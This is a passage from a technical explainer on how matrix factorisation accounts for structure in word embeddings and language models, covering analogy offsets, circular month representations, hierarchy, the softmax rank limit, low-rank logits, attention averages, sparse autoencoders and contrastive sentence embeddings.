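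Nearest neighbours explain only part of the effect, since the offset method beat the nearest-neighbour baseline in all 14 categories of question. With a context of five words on either side, the method averaged 60 percent against about 24 for the baseline. With two words on either side, it averaged 53 against about 11. The narrower context therefore gave a lower score but stronger evidence of a shared offset, because the gap over the baseline was wider. The method's accuracy ranged from 13 to 90 percent across categories. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) found similar unevenness when they compared parallelograms with human judgements of which relations are alike. They also found signs of deeper limits, which come from the geometric constraints on any vector space.

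Real offsets therefore have a part shared across pairs, as the attribute model predicts, and a large part specific to each pair, which the model leaves out or treats as noise.

### The circle of the year

Yes-or-no attributes describe the time of year poorly, because it varies continuously and repeats. In their 2026 work on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues start instead from the observation that how often two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves their co-occurrence relative to chance unchanged.

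For example, suppose the table gives each of the four seasons a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.4 with each neighbouring season and 0.1 with the opposite season.

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The eigenvectors are waves. To see why, let C(m) be the similarity of two points in the year that are m steps apart, and multiply the table by the list cos(kt), where t is the position in the year. The entry at t becomes the sum of C(m) · cos(k(t + m)) over all m. The season m steps later and the season m steps earlier have the same weight, and

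cos(k(t + m)) + cos(k(t − m)) = 2 cos(kt) cos(km).

So the sum equals cos(kt) times the sum of C(m) cos(km). The second factor is the same for every t, so the matrix only multiplies the wave by a constant, which makes the wave an eigenvector. The same holds for sin(kt), with the same constant. The only condition is that the wave fits into the year a whole number of times.

For the seasons this gives four patterns:

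| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 |

The pattern at 1.9 is the same for all four seasons, so principal component analysis removes it when it subtracts the average. The two patterns at 0.9 are a cosine and a sine wave, each completing one cycle per year. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by √0.9 puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), evenly spaced around a circle. The pattern at 0.3 raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues see this saddle when they plot the twelve months in three dimensions.

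Real months come close to the assumption. In Wikipedia, the month entries of M* (the bounded relative of PMI that word2vec approximately factorises) fall off roughly exponentially with the interval between months. This decline gives slow waves larger eigenvalues than fast ones, so the first two components show a circle and the later ones add ripples. Karkada and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the table and used it to predict the waves' frequencies and relative sizes. The predictions matched vectors computed from Wikipedia and the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Predictions of absolute size were less accurate, because the theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative.

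The word vector for *May* lies off the circle because *may* is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when computing the components. Full dates such as "January 1" don't have this ambiguity, and when they treated each date as a single word, all 365 followed the predicted curves.

### Timelines, maps and linear probes

Historical years don't wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are ends rather than neighbours. The eigenvectors are still waves, but the ends shift their frequencies away from whole numbers, and the first two components trace an open arc instead of a circle. The arc computed from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because the unusual number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry there.

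The same idea extends to two dimensions, as on a map. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The leading patterns then vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appear in word vectors, in a text embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B. This is the weakest of their comparisons because they both judged the match and chose the theory's two parameters by eye. For Gemma, they also discarded the first pattern because it separated states with two-token names, such as *New York*, from the rest.

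The waves also account for a finding that Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024. They trained linear probes to read the dates of events and the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's vectors, and the probes worked even on just the leading components. A probe's output is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, so if the entries are waves, it can be any sum of those waves, and position itself is one. For a position x between −1 and 1,

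x = (2/π) · [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

The first wave accounts for 61 percent of the variation in x, and the first five account for 89 percent. Karkada and colleagues prove that for a cyclic quantity such as the time of year, the best probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r, where r is the number of components. For a two-dimensional map, the guaranteed rate is slower, at 1/√r.

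To test this on word vectors, they trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020, tested them on 60 others and repeated this 100 times. Adding components made the readings finer. When there were as many components as training years, the error on the test years rose sharply, as usually happens when a probe has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. A standard penalty on large weights removed this spike.

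The timeline meets the standard of generalisation, because the probe can date years it was not trained on. But this is weaker evidence that the model has worked out a chronology than it seems. A probe can recover dates from the model's vectors as long as words co-occur less often the further apart they are in time.

### Trees

Some concepts are ordered by generality. A daisy is a kind of flower, and a flower is a kind of plant. WordNet, a database of English, records these "is-a" links, and the distance between two concepts is the number of links on the path between them. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) find that the average entry of M* in Wikipedia falls steadily with this distance. Their fitted curve, 1.967 · e^(−1.235 · distance), gives 0.57 for a concept and its parent, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.01 for concepts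 four links apart.

Applied to a small tree, the curve determines every eigenvector. Let *organism* branch into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. The largest of the seven eigenvalues are

| Eigenvalue | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | all seven words, with the same sign |
| 2.71 | *plant*, *flower*, *tree* against *animal*, *bird*, *fish* |
| 1.80 | *flower* against *tree* |
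| 1.80 | *bird* against *fish* |

The other three, from 1.72 down to 1.07, involve contrasts between the levels of the tree. So after the overall pattern, the components split the broadest branches first and the narrower ones later. The words *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *bus* in the earlier example form the bottom row of such a tree.

Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for regular trees of any size if co-occurrence depends only on distance and decreases with it. Swapping two sibling branches leaves all distances unchanged, so each eigenvector can be chosen either to have the same value for all words at the same level or to contrast the branches below a single node. They show that the leading contrast below a higher node has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the leading contrast below a lower one. WordNet is irregular, so the result is approximate for real vocabularies.

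Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, in which every concept above the bottom row has exactly two children. Only 21 concepts had enough unambiguous descendants to serve as the root of such a tree, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. They compared the predicted leading components with those of 2,048-dimensional word2vec-style vectors and those of Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. They measured the overlap between the first k predicted components and the first k actual ones, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages k/15 for random directions.

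Both sets matched the prediction much better than when Nava and Wyart shuffled the words' labels. Both also beat a stricter control, which kept the same 15 vectors and shuffled only their places in the tree. Trees with the same root often share words, so the thousands of samples amount to far fewer independent tests. Smaller trees of seven words allowed 144 roots, and most of these also beat the stricter control. The Gemma result is more striking because the predicted curve comes from Wikipedia counts and has no parameter fitted to Gemma. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but still better than the controls.

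Kiho Park and colleagues had explained hierarchy in language models differently, based on what a model needs to do. As Nava and Wyart describe it, this account treats a concept as a direction in the vector space, and moving along that direction should change the concept without changing unrelated ones. For example, changing a bird into a fish should leave it an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. Park and colleagues measured the angle between parent vectors, such as "animal", and their refinements in a language model and found it was close to 90 degrees.

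Co-occurrence alone produces the same right angles. In the earlier four-word example, *cat* was (0.671, 0.592, 0.447) and *dog* was (0.671, 0.592, −0.447) (omitting a fourth entry that is zero for both). Their average, which can stand for "animal", is (0.671, 0.592, 0). The refinement from "animal" to *cat* is (0, 0, 0.447), which is at right angles to the average. This happens whenever two siblings have vectors of equal length. Nava and Wyart ran Park and colleagues' measurement on vectors computed only from the fitted curve and found angles close to 90 degrees, though with more scatter than in Gemma.

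The right angles are therefore not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchy, though they don't rule one out. Park and colleagues' account also predicts what happens when someone moves a vector along one of these directions, which the word-count explanation does not.

### Deleting the direct evidence

All three derivations are open to the same objection. With enough dimensions, the dot products of the vectors reproduce the table, so a circle of months might only reflect the 144 entries for how often the months occur with one another. To show that factorisation has recovered something the months share with other words, one has to remove those entries and check whether the circle still appears.

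In the month experiment described earlier, Karkada and colleagues deleted cells from the matrix before factorising it. They used only 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, but the dot products between the months' vectors still came close to the deleted cells' original values.

The seasons show how this can happen. Suppose each season has h other words that behave exactly as its name does, such as *ski* for winter and *beach* for summer. Set all 16 cells among the four season names to zero, but leave their cells with the other words alone. Factorising this table in four dimensions gives the season names dot products equal to the deleted similarities multiplied by

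√(h / (h + 4)).

With one such word per season the factor is 0.45, with ten it is 0.85 and with a hundred it is 0.98. Even with one word per season, the names lie on a perfect circle, but the circle is smaller. *Winter* and *spring* become similar again because each resembles words that resemble each other.

Karkada and colleagues tried the same thing with real words. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to restore the order, but adding the number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not restore it. They had picked the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors followed the known order of the months, so the ten-word result is not fully independent. However, words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error as their number grew, but more slowly.

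Analogies still work after the same treatment. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues removed from the training text every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as *king* and *queen* or *man* and *woman*. The vectors still satisfied king − queen + woman ≈ man. Korchinski and colleagues, who describe this experiment, did the equivalent on their Wikipedia table by setting the cells for related pairs to zero, and accuracy hardly fell.

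Their model explains why. With 8 attributes there are 256 words, and 128 pairs that differ only in gender. Deleting the entries for these pairs changes 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. This can shift any eigenvalue by on the order of √256 = 16, while the eigenvalues for the attributes are on the order of 256. The gender direction barely moves, because it depends on how *king* and *queen* differ in the way they co-occur with all the other words. At high dimensions the deletion does add some noisy directions, which eventually spoil the analogies in the model.

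These deletions are the best evidence from word vectors that factorisation recovers a latent variable. The original table fixed the right answer in advance, and the factorisation had to reach it from other cells. The number words are a control, because a method that put the months in a circle regardless of the input would also have succeeded with the number words. But the experiments don't identify the variable beyond its effect on words. Anything with a yearly cycle in Wikipedia, including sports fixtures, would explain the results as well as the weather does. The experiments also don't show that any model computes with the circle.

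### One row for each word

The proofs cover word embeddings, where the table of counts completely determines the vectors. For language models, the evidence is that the observed shapes resemble the predicted ones. None of these deletion experiments retrained a language model on the reduced text.

Each derivation also deals with only one kind of structure. Karkada and colleagues have combined two kinds in a model where every word has both a season and a set of yes-or-no attributes. If the season and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their contributions to the PMI add, and each gets its own set of directions at right angles to the other's. No joint account includes hierarchy yet.

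The theory's largest gap is context. A table of counts has one row for *may*, which mixes the month with the verb, and Nava and Wyart had to exclude ambiguous words. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model only the name of each month, *May* was also out of place, and it stayed there through all the layers. When they wrote "The month of the year is May" instead, the distortion faded from layer to layer. Co-occurrence can explain the circle of months, but *May*'s move into it depends on the sentence, which a theory of fixed word vectors doesn't account for.

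## Factorisation inside transformers

Two claims link matrix factorisation to transformers. The first is that a transformer's last step is a factorisation, because it multiplies two thin matrices to get its predictions. The second is that researchers can find a trained model's concepts by factorising its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The first claim has a short proof, but that proof does not support the second, which is empirical.

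### The rank limit of the output layer

A transformer predicts the next token from its context, which here means all the tokens so far. Its layers turn the context c into one vector h_c with d entries. The model also has an output vector w_x for each token x in its vocabulary. The score of x, called its logit, is the dot product h_c · w_x, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

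P(x | c) = exp(h_c · w_x) / Z_c,

where Z_c is the sum of exp(h_c · w_x) over all tokens. Taking logarithms gives

log P(x | c) = h_c · w_x − log Z_c.

The logits form a matrix with a row for every context and a column for every token. This matrix is the product of a matrix of context vectors and the transpose of a matrix of token vectors, each with d columns, so its rank is at most d. To get log-probabilities, we subtract log Z_c, which is the same for every token in a row. We can include this term in the product by adding an entry to each vector, −log Z_c for the context and 1 for the token, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1.

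The limit applies to any network that ends in this way, however many layers come before. If the true table of log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) derived this limit for recurrent networks in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*.

A small d can prevent some words from ever being the most probable. Suppose d = 1 and the output vectors of *cold*, *mild* and *hot* are the single numbers −1, 0 and 1. For a context with the value h, their logits are −h, 0 and h. *Hot* is the most probable word if h is positive, and *cold* is if h is negative. At h = 0 all three tie, so no context can make *mild* more probable than both of the others. With d = 2, the three vectors can form the corners of a triangle, so that each word is the most probable in some contexts.

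Nobody knows the true probabilities for real language, so it is harder to say whether it exceeds the limit. Yang, Dai and colleagues argued that it does, because context affects prediction in many subtle ways (*north* often precedes *Korea* in news about international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history) and because linguists know of no set of a few hundred basic meanings that could be combined to make all the others. They also built a model without the limit, which computes several softmax distributions for each context and averages the probabilities. The logarithm of that average isn't a dot product, so the limit doesn't apply. On a standard set of newspaper text, the model's perplexity was 54.4, compared with 57.3 for a slightly larger ordinary model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.)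 The gain fits their hypothesis, though averaging several predictions might help for other reasons.

Current models have thousands of dimensions where earlier ones had hundreds, but their vocabularies are still far larger. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this bottleneck still restricts models to some extent. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes another problem, which occurs during training. Each vocabulary token has a logit, and the output layer has to compress the errors in all the logits into only as many numbers as the model has dimensions, which distorts the signal that the earlier layers learn from.

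The limit forces all contexts to share the same d columns, much as a factorisation of word counts does. But an untrained model with random weights has the same limit, so the limit alone is not evidence of grouping, generalisation or use, and any meaning in the columns has to come from training.

### What next-token training factorises

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, worked out which table this training leads to. The table has a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise, minus the average of its column. Unlike PMI, it ignores how often the word follows. Under their assumptions, long training makes the word and context vectors grow without limit, while the vectors' directions settle close to those given by the singular value decomposition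 of this table. They prove the match in symmetric cases and support it with experiments in others.

A small invented text shows what the factors contain. Suppose it has six contexts of the form "The organism that … is", and these words follow them:

| | moves | has leaves | has fur | has gills | has petals | has acorns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
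| tulip | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After subtracting the column averages, the largest singular value is √3, and its pattern across the words is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants. The other two singular values are both 1, and their patterns separate *dog* from *trout* and *tulip* from *oak*. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that if training minimises squared error, the model learns each pattern in a time inversely proportional to its singular value. Here it would learn the difference between animals and plants in 58 percent of the time it needs for the finer differences. They saw the same order in a two-layer transformer trained with the usual objective on sentences like these. It distinguished animals from plants by the twentieth pass through the data, but fully learned properties such as living in water only between the fortieth and the two-hundredth.

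On real text, the factors are harder to interpret. With 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from children's stories or Wikipedia, most single factors had no obvious meaning, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis grouped words by their signs on the first five to seven factors. One combination of signs picked out past-tense verbs, and others picked out proper names, months or numbers. This is evidence only of grouping, because five factors allow 32 combinations of signs and seven allow 128, and people named the groups after looking at the words in each one.

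The same method found nameable groups in GPT-2's output vectors, which form one of the two tables that the model multiplies. Nava and Wyart found the pattern of a taxonomy in the corresponding table of Gemma. The theory needs at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, and practical models have fewer. It also assumes that training can set every context vector freely.

### How a new sentence gets its row

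The main difference between a transformer and word2vec is that a transformer has to compute its context vectors, while word2vec looks up its vectors in a stored table with a row for each word. A transformer looks up its token vectors in the same way, but it can't look up a context vector because nearly every context is new. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible contexts of ten tokens. The model therefore computes each context vector from the tokens and their order.

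If someone factorised the exact table of a transformer's log-probabilities for a million sentences, the factors would reproduce every row in the table but provide no row for a new sentence. The network can handle a new sentence because of how it computes each row, which a factorisation of the finished table doesn't describe.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for regularities across the rows of a table of logits. Each row is a "history", such as *The capital of France*. Each column combines a "future", such as *is a city known for its*, with a possible next token, such as *food*. Each entry is the token's logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

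The output layer doesn't make this table low in rank. The columns for a single future have rank at most d, but the model must compute new context vectors for each further future, which can add up to d more. With thousands of futures, the limit exceeds the number of rows.

They filled in tables of up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each future, and computed the singular values. The i-th largest value was roughly proportional to i^(−α). The variation that a pattern accounts for is the square of its singular value, and the squares add up to a finite total only if α is above ½. In that case, a fixed number of patterns gives a fixed accuracy however large the table grows. Most trained models had an α slightly above ½, including OLMo-7b at 0.536, while OLMo-1b had 0.374 before training.

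These exponents imply how much of the variation the first 100 patterns capture, apart from the single largest pattern, which the fit leaves out.

| | Table with 10,000 rows | Unlimited table |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b, trained (α = 0.536) | 62% | 31% |
| OLMo-1b, untrained (α = 0.374) | 25% | 0% |

Training therefore creates much of the regularity, but calling it "low rank" is generous. If the curve for OLMo-7b held exactly, capturing 90 percent of the variation in an unlimited table would take about 40 trillion patterns. With an exponent of 0.6, it would take fewer than 60,000, so such extrapolations depend heavily on small differences in the fit.

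The regularity is still useful for prediction. If one history's row is approximately a weighted sum of other rows, the same weights should also work for futures not used to find them. Golowich and colleagues tested this with nonsense futures, which they made by shuffling all the tokens among the futures. Many of the linear relations between histories still held, and many also carried over from one model to another. By the three tests, the relations generalise, and they also group, since the histories with the closest rows mostly had related meanings.

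They then used the relations to write text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts, ran the model only on those other prompts plus the text generated so far, and mixed the resulting logits with the same weights. This worked to some extent even when the other prompts were shuffled nonsense. Across 50 targets and continuations of 15 tokens, the mixed predictions were closer to the model's real predictions than were those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the model with a shortened context. When they found the weights from next-token logits alone, the first token was good but later ones were much worse.

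To find the weights, however, they ran the model on the target prompt followed by many futures. The linear relations let them replace the target's row once they had measured it, but the model had to compute it first. (They expect that a different, weaker model could supply the weights, but haven't tested this.)

Golowich and colleagues prove that if the table has exact rank d or less at every position, some simple recurrent model gives identical predictions. This model keeps a state of d numbers and, for each token it reads, multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position. An exactly low-rank table therefore always comes with a rule for computing rows for new sentences. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence. However, real tables are only approximately low-rank, and the theorem shows only that such a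 rule exists, which leaves open whether a transformer computes anything like it.

### Average attention and what it leaves out

The transformer's layers produce these rows. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the attention part, units called heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that sum to 1, computes a "value" vector from each token, and adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the current token's vector. The MLP then applies a nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately.

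Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, asked how much of this can be predicted from averages. For every head, they measured the average attention from each token to each other token over a large body of text. If *October*'s average attention is 0.3 to *cold* and 0.7 to *was*, the head's predicted contribution to *October* is 0.3 times the value of *cold* plus 0.7 times the value of *was*, both computed from those tokens' average vectors. They then added up the heads' contributions and applied the model's own MLP to predict the next layer. Starting from the fixed input vectors, they repeated this prediction step up to the last layer without running the model on any text.

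They did this for the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up about two thirds of the text. The table gives the cosine between each token's predicted and true average vector, after subtracting the mean over all tokens and averaging over layers.

| Prediction from | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Word co-occurrence in place of attention | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
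| Each token processed alone | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| Average attention, shuffled among tokens | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.245 |

Counts of neighbouring words give fairly good predictions in GPT-2 and Gemma, which helps explain why theories based on co-occurrence describe language models at all. But they do only slightly better than processing each token alone, and average attention does better than both. In Qwen, a numerical instability in the first layer spoiled the co-occurrence result. Average attention is also a statistic of the trained model's behaviour, so its success doesn't show that word counts alone can explain the model. The predictions were clearly worse for two Llama models. The attention estimates were as accurate as in the other models, but applying the Llama models' MLP to an average vector gives a poor estimate of the MLP's average output.

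Averaging still gives *October* a single vector, whatever text it appears in. Adler and colleagues tested how much the particular text matters in Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They replaced the output of every head with an estimate that uses averages and the set of tokens present but ignores their order. For about the first hundred training steps, the replacement barely worsened the models' predictions, although their loss was falling by more than three nats (units of natural logarithm). After step 128, the damage increased sharply in all three models, which had 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters. It kept increasing through the period when models learn induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it.

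The early result is less remarkable than it sounds, because attention had learned almost nothing by then. A head's attention varied across tokens by a factor of only about 1.5, as expected from random weights, compared with more than 20 at the end of training. The models' learning up to that point was in their other parts. The later result is more informative, because by the end of training larger models had lower losses than smaller ones, but all three did about equally badly with the replacement in place. The advantage of size therefore seems to lie in the part of attention that averages don't capture.

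These experiments bear on the test of use because they change the computation and measure the effect on the output. They show that trained models depend on more than average statistics. Adler and colleagues trace the remainder to two sources: heads attend to unusual places in a particular text, and the tokens they attend to carry information from that text. The remainder is large in heads that other researchers had already linked to learning from examples in a prompt. A token-by-token table cannot store information from the surrounding text, including whatever identifies *May* as a month rather than a verb.

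### Factorising a model's activations

The claim about research methods starts from a different table. Researchers run a trained model on text and record a vector at some layer for each token. They stack these vectors as the rows of a table X and look for two tables whose product is close to it:

X ≈ Z D.

Each row of D is a "feature", a direction in the space of activations. Each row of Z lists how much of each feature is present in one token's vector. Researchers hope that the features correspond to concepts.

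Singular value decomposition gives the smallest error, but its directions have to be at right angles, and positive and negative contributions can cancel. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in either table, so features can only add up. It starts with random positive numbers and corrects Z and D in turn. Suppose a token's vector is (4, 2), the only feature is (2, 1) and its coefficient starts at 1. The feature's dot product with the data is 4×2 + 2×1 = 10, while its dot product with the current reconstruction, (2, 1), is 5. The method multiplies the coefficient by 10/5 = 2, which makes the reconstruction exact. Because both dot products are positive, the coefficient can't become negative. The method then corrects the features in the same way and repeats both steps until the error stops falling.

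The constraint often gives features that look like parts, such as eyes and noses in pictures of faces, but it doesn't always determine a unique set of features. Suppose two neurons (single entries of the activation vector) have the values (2, 1) for *cat* and (1, 2) for *dog*. One exact factorisation uses a feature for each neuron, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and describes *cat* as twice the first feature plus the second. Another uses one feature for each animal, (2, 1) and (1, 2). We get the first factorisation if we prefer features that involve few neurons, and the second if we prefer descriptions that use few features.

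### Groups of neurons

Activations in language models can be negative, so researchers mostly use semi-non-negative factorisation, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets features have either sign. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied it to the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They extracted 100 to 400 features per layer and kept only the largest entries of each, so each feature is a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. Multiplying a feature by the MLP's output weights gives the direction in which that group changes the token's vector.

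To check whether the features mean anything, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts in which each feature was strongest, then write five new sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activations, and they averaged these values over each set of five. The score is the logarithm of the fitting sentences' average divided by the neutral sentences' average, so it is positive if the feature matches the fitting sentences better.

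More than 75 percent of the features had a positive score. This is evidence of generalisation, because each feature was described before it was tested on new sentences. The evidence is limited, however, since a feature unrelated to its description would still score above zero about half the time. The scores were about as good as those of large, publicly available sparse autoencoders (the main alternative method) and better than those of autoencoders with the same number of features and the same data. Some of the autoencoder features had descriptions from an existing public collection, so differences in the descriptions may have affected the comparison.

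It is also unclear whether a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Shafran and colleagues list "The word 'resonate'" as one of Llama's concepts, but even a network with random weights starts every occurrence of *resonates* from the same vector, so factorising its activations could well produce a feature for that word. Another concept covers *enacted*, *establishing* and *implement*, which are different words that random weights would not be expected to group. Running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the model would distinguish these two kinds of feature. It might also explain why scores were comparatively high in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues suggest that concepts are less entangled there, but the first layer is also where a token's vector depends most on which token it is.

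The paper's best evidence for abstraction comes from factorising the features again. Features for JavaScript and Python merged into one for programming. The features for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, which represents what the seven days have in common, and each day also had additional neurons specific to it.

They also tested whether the features could steer the model's output. They gave the model the words "I think that", amplified or reversed one feature while it continued the text, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the results for fluency and for presence of the feature's concept. They report that their features steered the text better than both features from sparse autoencoders and the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept. Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, but not whether the model relies on it in ordinary text.

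*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses the same factorisation to remove knowledge from a model. It finds the features specific to a concept and edits the MLP weights to erase them, and it also edits the token embeddings. It is uncertain how well these results hold at a larger scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the method as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations and notes that systematic large comparisons are still scarce.

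### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also approximates X by Z D, but trains a small network to compute the coefficients. For an activation vector x, it calculates

z = max(0, xE + b) and x̂ = zD + c,

where E, D, b and c are learned numbers and the maximum sets every negative coefficient to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. There are usually many more features than dimensions, and each token uses only a few. Since E and b work for any vector, the autoencoder can compute the coefficients for a new sentence directly, whereas an ordinary factorisation has to solve for them.

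As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the reconstruction. Suppose a vector is 2 times a feature of length 1, and λ is 0.5. The best coefficient minimises (2 − z)² + 0.5z, which gives z = 1.75, so the reconstruction is an eighth too short. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

To see how much a reconstruction loses, researchers replace x with x̂ in the model and measure how well it still predicts text. They often report the "loss recovered", which compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from replacing x with zeros. If the loss is 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.5 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 9.5 of 10, or 95 percent. The percentage is this high only because zeros raise the loss so much. An increase from 2 to 2.5 can undo most of what a model gained from training. When OpenAI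 tested an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features may be real, but they leave out a part of the vector that the model's predictions depend on, and nobody knows which concepts that part contains.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) addresses a different problem, that of concepts which form a manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or surface). If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, four features pointing east, north, west and south can reconstruct every month exactly, with at most two active at a time. Twelve features, one for each month, are also exact but need only one active at a time, so the penalty favours them. Each would pass a detection test for its own month, but none represents the time of year, which is what the months share.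 The order of the months is recorded only in the angles between features, which a list of labelled features leaves out.

The example also shows how two training runs can learn different features. Rotating the four features by 30 degrees, the angle between adjacent months, leaves the error and the penalty unchanged, so the random starting values decide which version a run ends with. This also happens in practice, according to the title of a paper cited in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025): *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. A feature that appears in only one of several runs could still be useful for steering, but it is weak evidence that the model has that concept as a unit.

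Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show which features the model uses, because different parts of a network can use the same vector in different ways. One part might respond to December, to recall a holiday, while another responds to how wintry the month is. If each month has its own feature, the holiday part depends on one feature and the winter part on all twelve. If the features are instead the circle's two coordinates, the winter part becomes simple, but the holiday part needs both coordinates. Putting both sets into one dictionary doesn't help, since each already accounts for the whole vector and adding them would count it twice. The activations alone aren't enough to choose between these descriptions without evidence about what the later layers read.

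## How sentence distances are learned and how well they match human judgement

A transformer computes one vector per token at every layer, but a search engine that looks for passages on the same subject needs one vector per passage. Engineers combine the token vectors into one, and in most cases then train the model further so that passages with more similar meanings have a higher cosine between their vectors.

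### From many vectors to one

Pooling is the name for the combining step. The usual method, mean pooling, averages the vectors of a text's n tokens entry by entry:

s = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, say that averaging token vectors is the most widely used method because it is simple and works well. They also point out that an average hides how a feature is spread across a sentence. A feature with strength 1 in each of four tokens has the same average as a feature with strength 4 in one token and 0 in the other three. With fixed word vectors, an average also ignores word order. A transformer's token vectors already contain information about neighbouring words, so some of the order survives.

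BERT, which Google released in 2018, offers an alternative. It puts a marker in front of every text, and since the marker isn't a word, its vector can collect information from the whole sentence. In GPT-type models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the full text. But an untuned model computes that vector to predict the next token. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2024) note in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* that a common token such as "The" is often the most likely next token regardless of what the sentence means.

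PromptEOL, a 2023 method, avoids this problem by asking the model to sum up the sentence in one word and using the vector from which it would predict that word as the sentence's embedding. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tries to improve such embeddings by reversing the text, still without training.

### The contrastive loss

Contrastive training pulls the vectors of matched texts together and pushes those of unmatched texts apart. Most current encoders (models that produce such vectors) minimise some version of this loss:

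L = −log { exp(cos(x, x⁺)/τ) / [exp(cos(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(x, xⱼ)/τ)] }.

The sentence x is the anchor, x⁺ is its match, and the xⱼ are non-matches, usually the other sentences in the same training batch. The exponential turns each cosine into a positive number. The fraction is the match's share of the total, which can be read as the probability of picking the match from all the candidates. The loss is 0 if that share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in cosine affect the shares.

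Take the anchor "A child is playing in the garden", with invented cosines and τ = 0.1.

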